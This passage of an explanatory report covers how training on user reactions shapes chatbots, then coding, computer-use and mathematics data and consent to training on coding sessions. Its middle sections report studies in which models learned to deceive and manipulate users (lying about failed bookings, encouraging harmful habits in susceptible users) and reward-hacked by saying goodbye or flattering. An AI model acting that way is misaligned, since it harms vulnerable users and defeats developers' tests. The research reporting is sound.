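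OpenAI still trains on users' reactions. GPT-5 has a component that chooses which model should answer each question, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models manually. Some users did not welcome GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the strong bonds that people had formed with the older models, including people who showed no sign of delusion. A company that trains on approval may therefore lose some users' approval when it corrects the behavior that this training produced.

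In October 2025 OpenAI extended its tests beyond flattery, adding one for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports better results than its predecessor's on a test of emotional reliance among teenagers. The company has been less specific about flattery. When it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, a research lead said the model was less sycophantic but gave no figure, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports. In October 2026, a year and a half after the rollback, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* still described a growing effort by OpenAI to have ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

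### An experiment with simulated users

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. In each round, the model held many short conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model on the replies rated especially good or bad and started the next round with the updated version. They prepared 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, in which they expected bad behaviour to earn good ratings.

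| Situation | Why a bad reply could earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | The user wanted support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | The user could not see that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk enjoyed it at first and rated later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
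| Political questions | The user wanted agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these situations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the susceptible users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It still singled out the susceptible users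 when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something in the notes set them apart.

This happens because singling users out raises the model's reward. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sensible advice and 2% only of encouragement, and approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A model that gives everyone sensible advice scores 0.98 on average, one that encourages everyone scores 0.02, and one that can tell the two groups apart scores 1.00. Singling people out adds only 0.02 to the sensible model's score, but no other change in behaviour would raise it at all. An A/B test of the model that singles people out would show slightly happier users on average.

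The usual safeguards did not work well. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's results on standard safety tests but reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but it led to a subtler fault in the booking conversations, where the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change from the original model, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

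The models were small by today's standards, and no real people rated their replies. Williams and colleagues also concede that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic. Later evidence from live products supports a milder version of the finding. OpenAI concluded from GPT-4o that ratings from real users can push a model towards flattery. Later evidence on safeguards is somewhat more encouraging, since OpenAI's direct penalty for sycophancy seems to have reduced it in real conversations.

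It is still unclear whether commercial models single out susceptible users. The results that OpenAI and Meta have published are averages over all users, over paying and free users, or over types of conversation, and in the simulation such averages hid the harm. Memory features give commercial models the information about users that they would need to single out the susceptible ones. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

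### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to earn more of these "love" reactions and tested it on real users. They first checked whether hearts were a sensible target. Users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and the people who give hearts may be the ones who already like the product.

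Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get one, using a million replies in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%. Its predictions for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated closely (0.95) with how many hearts each had received in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

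| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 37. They treat every message as independent, though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true margin is probably wider. Even so, an effect of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. They write in the introduction that the gain of up to 28% came while "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but that is hard to accept for the most strongly trained version, whose helpfulness score fell by 16%.

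The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model wished them well and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

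The side effects depended on which reaction Meta had chosen. Training on whether people continue the conversation would instead have rewarded the model for avoiding endings and continuing to ask questions. Training on hearts also did little to reward accuracy or caution. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give hearts to refusals. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth is much of what people want but bad advice can do real harm.

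### CharacterFlywheel: training for engagement

Meta aimed to increase engagement with its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A developer cannot directly calculate how a small change to a model's weights will affect the number of people who return next week. Nie and colleagues compare the task to climbing a hill whose shape they can only estimate near where they stand. They estimate it with a preference model, which they train on annotators' rankings of how engaging each reply is and update with new conversations after each release.

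The estimate goes out of date quickly. A preference model trained on rankings up to a November 2024 batch predicted annotators' choices in a December batch of live chats with only 54.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Fresh conversations also helped the chat model. Meta trained two versions that differed only in whether their prompts came from recent or older use, and the one trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth of engagement.

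Meta measured engagement in two ways over a one-week test:

breadth = the average, over all users, of the share of periods in which a user was active

depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all

Neither measure is enough alone. Suppose half of 100 users send 10 messages a week and the other half send 30, which gives a depth of 20. If 25 of the lighter users leave, the remaining 75 send 1,750 messages, and depth rises 17% to 23.3 even though the product has lost a quarter of its users and an eighth of its messages. Anyone who also tracked breadth would see it fall.

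Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight more versions, seven of which improved engagement over the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some gains came from new features, such as letting the characters send pictures without being asked, which helped raise breadth by a further 2.1%. Total engagement grew strongly, though Nie and colleagues do not attribute all of the growth to the models.

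Version 12 was the exception. Breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. On users' conversations, Meta's preference model had scored this version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Version 12 had become very good at getting high scores from the preference model in situations like those in its training data, but no better at holding real people's interest. It also used far more emojis.

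Meta now treats a very high score, or a wide gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The preference model should choose a new version's replies less than 65% of the time, ideally about 60%. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. Three versions are a small sample, but the rule is easy to apply and could stop a bad version before it reaches users.

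Meta also decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It had tried several, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found that people often skip rating a question the model asks early on and rate only the final answer, so a model trained on ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Cursor's reward for edits, by contrast, produced too many questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, and the researchers link this to the trouble with GPT-4o. Meta kept its predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose which replies the model should imitate.

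Correcting the reward does not always correct the behaviour. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the replies before the preference model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of the earlier conversation in the training prompts, so Meta had to clean up those prompts as well.

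The characters improved in ways that mattered to the product. In tests with mildly provocative conversations, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Skills less important to the product declined. On a hard mathematics benchmark, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the general Llama model that Meta uses as its baseline. On a basic programming test, version 7 scored 66.6% and the baseline scored 86.0%. Meta monitored these scores but aimed only for adequate performance on such tests.

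### Where approval is a good guide

Han and colleagues argue that a company that does not learn from its users relies on guidelines written by its staff and applied by paid annotators, who may want quite different things from the people using the product. This is a strong argument for training on use. Users bring problems that a laboratory would not think of, and they know best whether an answer met their need. A company that ignores their reactions still has to decide what they should want. Defenders can also argue that if training on reactions goes wrong, a live test will reveal it before most users are affected.

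Meta's results support a good part of this. Over 15 versions, the rate at which the characters wrongly refused harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies became less common. Meta also found in live conversations that the characters were answering Hindi messages in English, and its corrections reduced such failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test. The live test of version 12 showed that Meta's own preference model had rated that version far too highly.

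But the A/B test of version 12 worked because engagement failed to rise. With GPT-4o, the test results looked good and supported release. A live test can't catch a version that does well on the chosen measure by harmful means. OpenAI learned from its users' reactions within days, but by then it had released the model to everyone.

The best direct evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them comes from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026) describes its two parts in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. In the first, 11 models answered real requests for advice and endorsed the user's behaviour far more often than people did. On about 2,000 posts from an online forum where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In the second, a set of experiments with 2,405 people,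 a single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants surer they were right and less willing to apologize or reconcile. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

That last finding raises a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people return to the model that flatters them, measuring return visits will reward flattery just as a thumbs-up does. The study covers single conversations and does not show what happens over months, when some people may tire of constant agreement or come to regret the advice. But someone who loses a friend after a quarrel may never connect the loss with a chatbot's encouragement, and the friend has no way to rate the chatbot's response.

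The evidence therefore supports learning from reactions when people can soon see the fault for themselves, as with a needless refusal, a reply in the wrong language or a character that forgets its role. The objection is stronger when the harm comes later, falls on someone else or stays hidden, as with personal advice or a booking that silently failed. Companionship is harder to judge because people use Meta's characters largely for enjoyment, so time spent with them is partly the benefit. But more engagement could mean that people are happier or that they are finding it harder to stop, and Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' well-being. Meta already assigns users to different versions at random, so it could ask a sample from each group, a few months later, how they are sleeping, whether they see their friends and whether they are glad of the time they spent.

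## Coding, computer use and mathematics: how far products decide what improves

Meta's decision to train its characters for engagement clearly affected what they could do, leaving them well behind its general model in mathematics. It is harder to tell how far such product decisions explain which capabilities grow across the industry, because some skills may be easier to practise and check than others. Coding, computer use and mathematics make a useful comparison because AI companies have had very different amounts of user data for each. *Computer use* here means operating ordinary software as a person does, with a screen, mouse and keyboard.

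### Four routes of influence

A product can influence later models through at least four routes. On the *data route*, the company trains models on records of what people do in the product. On the *revenue route*, income leads the company to put more computing power and staff into the abilities customers pay for. The *measures route* is the choice of what to score in training and what a new version must achieve before release. The *tools route* covers what the company builds around the model, such as the programs it can operate and the simulated workplaces used to train it.

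Suppose a company sells an agent for spreadsheets. It trains the next version partly on customers' corrections, taken from session logs, and subscriptions pay for ten more engineers. Managers decide to maximize the share of formulas that customers keep, and the engineers build a replica of the spreadsheet program for the agent to practise in. If a law banned training on session logs, the company would lose the corrections as training data but keep its engineers, its target and its replica. The agent would probably go on improving at spreadsheets, though perhaps more slowly.

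Economists have a theory of the revenue route. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treats the direction of invention as a business decision. An inventor who could improve the technology of either of two groups of workers, A and B, compares the profits:

profit from A / profit from B = (p_A / p_B)^(1/β) × (N_A / N_B).

Here p is the price of what each group produces, N is the number of workers who could use the technology, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. Higher prices and larger markets both attract invention. If β is one half, and group A is four times as large as group B but its products sell for half as much, the two are equally attractive, since (1/2)² × 4 = 1. AI companies face a similar choice between groups such as programmers and people who make videos. The theory predicts where effort will go, but not where it will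 succeed.

OpenAI made a choice of this kind in March 2026, when it decided to close Sora, a video app that had gone viral after its launch the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and other productive work. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), which reports the remark, describes the products OpenAI cut as unprofitable and mentions a possible stock market listing. A product can evidently attract many users, and the data they generate, and still lose its computing power because it is unprofitable. Sora's popularity had already faded by March, though, so OpenAI gave up less than the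 app's launch would suggest.

### Coding: heavy use and cheap checks

Companies have more detailed records of use for coding than for any other capability. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of records from the agent in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The sample covers one week of June 2026 in the United States, with 3.2 million users, about 13 million sessions and 775 million tool calls. The median session lasted just over four minutes and contained three user messages, but one in ten lasted about three hours or more.

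Between messages, the agent mostly worked by itself. It started 87% of the calls to the underlying model, usually in response to the result of its own last action. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. In 19% of turns, the agent alternated between reading code, editing it and checking the result, often by running a build or a test, which can reveal a failure without feedback from a person. In another 9%, it went through a long series of failures and retries, with a median of 36 calls to the model.

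These records contain timings, tool names and whether each action succeeded, but no prompts or code. They are good evidence of how much people use coding agents, but not of how much of that use GitHub can train on.

For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people. People were writing new code in 25% of the sessions and fixing something broken in 26%. Another 17% involved operating software, for example deploying or monitoring it. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

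Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent on repairs fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. These figures would give a product manager good reason to ask for better handling of documents and data, even if none of the sessions were used for training.

Progress in coding also shapes use, because people bring an agent the work that it can already do, so such figures can't establish that use is driving the progress. The published shares are consistent with repairs becoming a smaller share because the models made fewer mistakes, because newcomers from other professions wanted different things, or because Anthropic added features.

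The larger difficulty is that coding has both heavy use and cheap automatic checks. Suppose we could put every capability's progress on one scale and write it as

progress = a + b·U + c·C,

where U is the amount of user data and C is how easily a program can check the work, each running from 0 to 1. Coding is close to 1 on both. If coding improved by 10 points and a skill with neither advantage improved by 2, then a = 2 and b + c = 8. The values b = 7 and c = 1 would fit these results perfectly, and so would b = 1 and c = 7. In one case a ban on training from sessions would cost coding most of its extra progress, and in the other it would cost very little. More data about coding sessions won't settle this. We need capabilities that have one advantage without the other.

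| | Cheap and reliable checks | Costly or partial checks |
|---|---|---|
| Much user data | Coding | Companionship, personal advice |
| Little user data | Research mathematics | Computer use |

Even in coding, automatic checks cover only part of people's real work. Anthropic counts a session as a *verified success* only if the person achieved their aim and there is hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. Among sessions in which people in software jobs changed code, 34% met this standard, while 89% achieved at least part of the aim. Some of the gap is half-finished work. The rest seems to have satisfied the user without producing anything a program could verify, and users' reactions are probably most valuable for this kind of work.

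Experiments in coding also suggest that session data add something beyond automatic checks. Training on live sessions improved Cursor's Composer by a few percent on measures of what users kept and complained about. But Composer had already been trained extensively in simulation, so the gain is little evidence of how good a coding model could become with no user data.

### Computer use: improvement without customers

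Developers of computer-use agents started with much less data. Programmers have published code and its change history for decades, but hardly anyone publishes a record of their clicks. According to *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a family of such agents, no naturally occurring dataset captures realistic multi-step tasks, and human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. Several teams have therefore built training loops in which models generate most of the data.

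The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, describes an early training loop in which each model generates data for the next. In each cycle, the latest model attempts many tasks and a validation step sorts the results. Good attempts become examples for the next model to imitate, while weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. ByteDance then trains the model again, finishing with reinforcement learning, and the improved model produces a larger share of good attempts in the next cycle.

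People still took part in this loop as paid annotators. Some installed a recorder on their own computers and spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. ByteDance recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to work through unfamiliar ones, mistakes included. Other annotators watched the agent in a virtual computer and either accepted each action it proposed or replaced it with a better one. Cursor gets similar corrections from its customers as they work, whereas ByteDance had to hire people to make them.

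Alibaba's AgenticQwen goes further and simulates the customers too. It calls software tools directly instead of reading a screen, but this is closely related to computer use. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training that begins with tasks that have a single correct path, such as finding, booking and confirming a flight. After each round, a larger model adds branches, such as having to search for a train because the flight is sold out. The larger model then creates a new task by changing the circumstances so that the new branch is the right answer. In some tasks the simulated customer also tries to mislead the agent, for example by demanding a cash refund that only gold members can have.

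The smaller AgenticQwen model's average score on two sets of tool-use tests rose from 23.8 to 47.4. The larger model that wrote its tasks, simulated its customers and graded its work scored 52.0, so the smaller model had closed about 84% of the gap. Lyu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because they expected diminishing returns. They did not test this with a fourth round, but the expectation is reasonable, since a model has less to gain as it approaches the level of the model that writes and grades its tasks.

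*CUA-Master* tests this limit more directly. Its developers collect instructional videos from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, and a strong *annotator* model infers the clicks and keystrokes in each video. The system splits these demonstrations into reusable pieces, combines them into new tasks with automatic checks, and uses the trained model's failures to decide what to collect next. The trained model has 27 billion parameters and started as Alibaba's general Qwen-3.5. Its score rose from 54.6 to 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, and from 13.5 to 43.9 on WeaveBench, which mixes on-screen work with typed commands.

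The loop produced these gains of more than 25 points without any product users. However, when each version of the model annotated the data for its own successor, the improvement was "relatively limited", while stronger annotators consistently produced larger gains. This kind of loop seems to need outside knowledge, but a better model or people who explain their work in videos may supply it instead of customers.

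User data may still have contributed to progress in computer use. All three systems build on general models from companies with very popular chatbots, and those companies have not published everything that went into those models. If users' conversations helped to train Qwen or ByteDance's Seed models, the computer-use agents inherited some of the benefit. The strong models used as annotators may also have passed on what they learned from their own users.

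The benchmarks also omit some of the work that customers care about most. The predecessor of *Fara-1.5* produced checked examples from live websites for about $1 per task. But an agent practising on the open web has no account, so its examples don't cover what happens after a successful login, how a shop confirms a purchase or how a message gets sent. The developers therefore built replicas of applications that involve these steps and filled them with realistic data. Real user sessions would already contain the steps, along with private information and actions that are hard to undo.

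### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta has one of the largest user bases in the world, but it still sought recordings of people at work. In April 2026 it told employees in the United States that software on their work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in selected applications. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the recordings were for training AI, writing that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]" (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The models struggled with simple tasks such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts.

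Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), drawing on reporting by *Business Insider*, describes their worries about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and about training their own replacements. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported the suspension on 22 June, and it was still in force in September.

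Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the episode is not evidence that they would have been useful for training. It does suggest that Meta, which could afford extensive simulation, thought data on real behaviour was worth considerable trouble. It also shows that a company without a popular agent can seek such data by recording its employees. OpenAI reportedly took a similar approach in January, asking contractors through the training-data firm Handshake AI to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs.

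### Mathematics: exact checks and few customers

In the autumn of 2026, AI made rapid progress in research mathematics, even though research mathematicians are a tiny market and no AI company has a product in which millions of people prove new theorems. This suggests that large advances do not require large amounts of user data.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two weeks later, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.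 *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Exact checking helps explain how this could happen without customers. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a checker makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The checker finds any correct proofs, and training can make similar reasoning more likely. Without a checker, the company would need experts to find the roughly five correct proofs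 among the 500 attempts.

Lean's check is more reliable than any user's reaction, and more reliable than most software tests, which check only what someone thought to test. The same difference in reliability affected how Lyu and colleagues trained AgenticQwen. They also used problems that require reasoning and web searches, but they let the system invent harder versions only of the mathematical ones, because those usually have a single answer that is easy to verify. They kept an invented problem only if the larger model reached the same answer three times. This test is weaker than Lean's, since a model can make the same mistake three times, but it also works without customers.

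Progress in mathematics therefore shows that a capability can advance without a mass of users. It is weaker evidence that user data contributed nothing. Lean is a programming language, so a proof of 17 million lines is also a very large piece of software. A model may have learned from coding sessions how to organize long projects, recover from errors and keep using a tool until it works. ByteDance saw similar transfer in UI-TARS-2, where general reinforcement learning carried over substantially to agent tasks. If Claude or OpenAI's models learned part of what they needed for mathematics from coding customers, mathematics fits less neatly in the "little user data" row of the table.

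Experts also guided the work. Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A few mathematicians on staff may provide better feedback than a million subscribers, though subscribers do ask chatbots about mathematics, mostly at the level of homework. Outsiders cannot tell how much any of this mattered while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their training mixtures private. To find out, a company would have to train a comparable model without its users' sessions and see whether it could still produce the proofs.

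The advance is also hard to explain with a simple version of the revenue route, because companies put a lot of computing power into problems that few customers would pay to solve. They may have wanted publicity, or expected better reasoning to pay off later in coding and science. Income from coding may also have paid for the chips. Revenue still matters in all of these cases, but companies don't invest in each capability in proportion to the revenue from its own customers, as they would if they applied Acemoglu's formula product by product.

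We can learn little from the mathematical results about skills that no program can check, such as giving wise advice about a quarrel or suiting a presentation to its audience. For these skills, a company depends on somebody's judgment, and users are one of the few sources of judgment that grow with the product.

### How strong each route is

Of the ways a product can influence what its model gets better at, the company's choice of what to measure has the strongest support. When Meta's researchers varied only the weight given to heart reactions, the models' helpfulness and habits changed. A company can therefore alter a model by changing what it optimizes for, even if the users and their data stay the same.

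People still do much of the work of setting targets. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a Meta model design tests for AI research agents, including one on whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. When a person gave only a one-sentence aim, the Meta model scored 84.4 out of 100 on the resulting test. When a person specified the task in detail and chose the source material, the Meta model's score fell to 43.5, and a model that took no part in the process fell from 81 to 39.1. A hard but valid test gives developers a target, so whoever specifies it has some influence over what improves next. Each test had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues expect people's contribution to shrink as models get better.

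Products can also influence the tests. The 89 tasks in *SWE-WhatIf* come from recorded coding sessions, and 82 are in English, four in Chinese and three in Vietnamese. A developer that treated the benchmark as a target would be improving its model for the people who happened to share their sessions. To measure the effect of such choices, a company could train copies of one model with the same data and computing power but different targets. It could then test the copies on a wide range of skills that none of the targets covers.

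The evidence that tools help is also strong, at least for what a model can do at a given moment. CUA-Master scored 43.9 on WeaveBench when it could use both the screen and typed commands, 11.5 with commands alone and 6.6 with the screen alone. WeaveBench is meant for agents that combine the two methods, which exaggerates the difference, but the effect is too large to dismiss. UI-TARS-2's score on a set of difficult web searches rose from 7.0% to 29.6% when it could use tools beyond the screen.

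Good environments also produce more training data. CUA-Master saves the state of the computer at intervals, so an agent that makes a mistake can return to the last good state instead of starting over. On tasks with 40 component operations across three applications, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 49.8%. It is less certain that tools determine which abilities improve over the long run, because a skill learned in one environment may transfer to others. A fair test would train copies of a model in different environments, with the same amount of practice for each, and then test every copy in all of them.

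Revenue clearly influences where companies direct their effort, as OpenAI's retreat from video shows, but the evidence that it affects capabilities is only moderate. Companies tend to invest where they already expect technical progress, so investment and progress would rise together even if the money made little difference. A better test would be a change in income unrelated to technical promise, such as when a law suddenly closes a market. If companies published how much computing power and staff time they gave to each capability, researchers could check whether progress then slowed in the affected capability but not in others.

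How much user data improves a model depends on the capability. The effect is modest but real for work close to the product, and potentially large where users' judgment is the main guide to quality. Rapid progress does not always require user data. Mathematics is the clearest example, and the evidence from computer use points the same way. It is unknown how much user data contributes overall to the best commercial models.

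Measuring that contribution would take a controlled comparison. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) provides a useful small-scale design. It compares training sets of 512 coding tasks each, with the original and cleaned-up sets matched for difficulty, and tests the resulting models on projects that do not appear in the training data. In one further set, 77 tasks that the starting model had never solved were replaced with tasks that it sometimes solved. This made the set easier than the others, so any difference in the results could come from the difficulty of the tasks as well as their quality.

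A company with a coding product could apply this design to its users' sessions. It would train three copies of one model, one on tasks from customers, one on tasks from paid testers and one on simulated tasks, keeping difficulty, rewards and computing power the same. It would then test the copies on customers' later work, on unfamiliar kinds of coding and on mathematics. If the starting model had already learned from customers' sessions, all three copies would share the benefit and the comparison would understate it.

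The test would have to be large. If each copy solves about half the tasks, then the number of independent attempts per copy needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

Benchmarks with a few hundred problems are too small to measure how much companies need their session logs, but a popular coding product handles far more tasks than this in a day. The companies that hold the logs are therefore best placed to find out.

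## GitHub Copilot and Claude Code: consent to training on coding sessions

A company that wants to train on session logs needs its users to agree, or at least not to opt out. Two leading makers of coding agents have changed their terms to allow such training. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer account holders, including Claude Code users, whether it could train on their sessions. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained on individual Copilot users' interaction data unless they opt out.

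### Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic's change covered its Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to answer it, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* gave the original deadline as 28 September. After the October deadline, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep their sessions for five years if they allowed training, or for 30 days, as before, if they refused.

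The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes Anthropic's consent pop-up, which had a large black "Accept" button and a small switch for training that was already turned on. BGR wrote that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically, while Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* described the arrangement as training by default. Both are partly right. Someone who ignored the pop-up had not agreed to anything, but someone who pressed "Accept" to get back to work had agreed to training, perhaps without noticing the switch.

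The new terms applied to new sessions and to old ones that a user resumed. Programmers often return to unfinished work, and Anthropic says the data it may use includes the entire related conversation. A programmer who reopened an old session may therefore have let the company use work done under the earlier terms.

Even when users refuse training, Anthropic may train on conversations they rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it may use sessions flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. In an earlier version of its *Data usage* page, Anthropic promised not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code users and to store transcripts sent with bug reports for only 30 days. By October 2025, it was keeping those transcripts for five years and said it might use the feedback to improve its products and services.

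### GitHub's default

GitHub could begin training on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users on 24 April unless they opted out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub use their data for product improvement stayed opted out. GitHub may use prompts and the code sent with them, answers that the user accepted or changed, surrounding code, comments, file names, the structure of the project, how the user moves around the project, use of features such as chat, and ratings of suggestions.

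GitHub does not train on private projects "at rest", meaning code that is merely stored on its servers. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private project, Copilot processes some of the code, and GitHub may train on that part. A programmer who read only that GitHub does not train on private code could easily assume that this code is excluded too.

GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including its owner Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, a user's opt-out also applies to the affiliates. Opting out stops collection from that point on, but GitHub does not promise to withdraw data it has already collected. In the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent but gives people a right to object. It has said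 it may keep interaction data for up to five years, though often for less time.

GitHub's main argument for the change is that acceptance rates rose after it trained on Microsoft employees' sessions. It expects customers' sessions to extend the gain to a wider range of work, and it also planned to add its own employees' sessions. Its announcement gives no figures, and part of the rise may come from Copilot making fewer suggestions, as with Cursor's Tab. The results probably do show that real sessions help, but not how much customers' sessions would add to what GitHub already gets from staff.

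### The policies at the end of 2026

Neither company has since changed its basic approach. In November 2026, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* found that GitHub might still train on individual users' prompts, answers and code unless they opted out. The review lists a fourth plan, Max, and GitHub had warned in the spring that the list of products might grow. Anthropic still trains on consumer sessions when the training setting is on.

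Related terms have changed, mostly to let the companies keep or use more data. In August GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot's chat on its website and mobile app with its cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September. It would then keep chats for the life of the account instead of 28 days. Users who declined the merged service would lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app. Longer storage gives GitHub more material it could train on if a user has never opted out, or if its terms change again, though it does not itself permit training.

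Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its privacy policy, with effect from 8 July 2026, to explain how it uses personal data when Claude works as an agent. The revision also allowed Anthropic to collect biometric data for the first time, but only with consent.

### Whose work the models learn from

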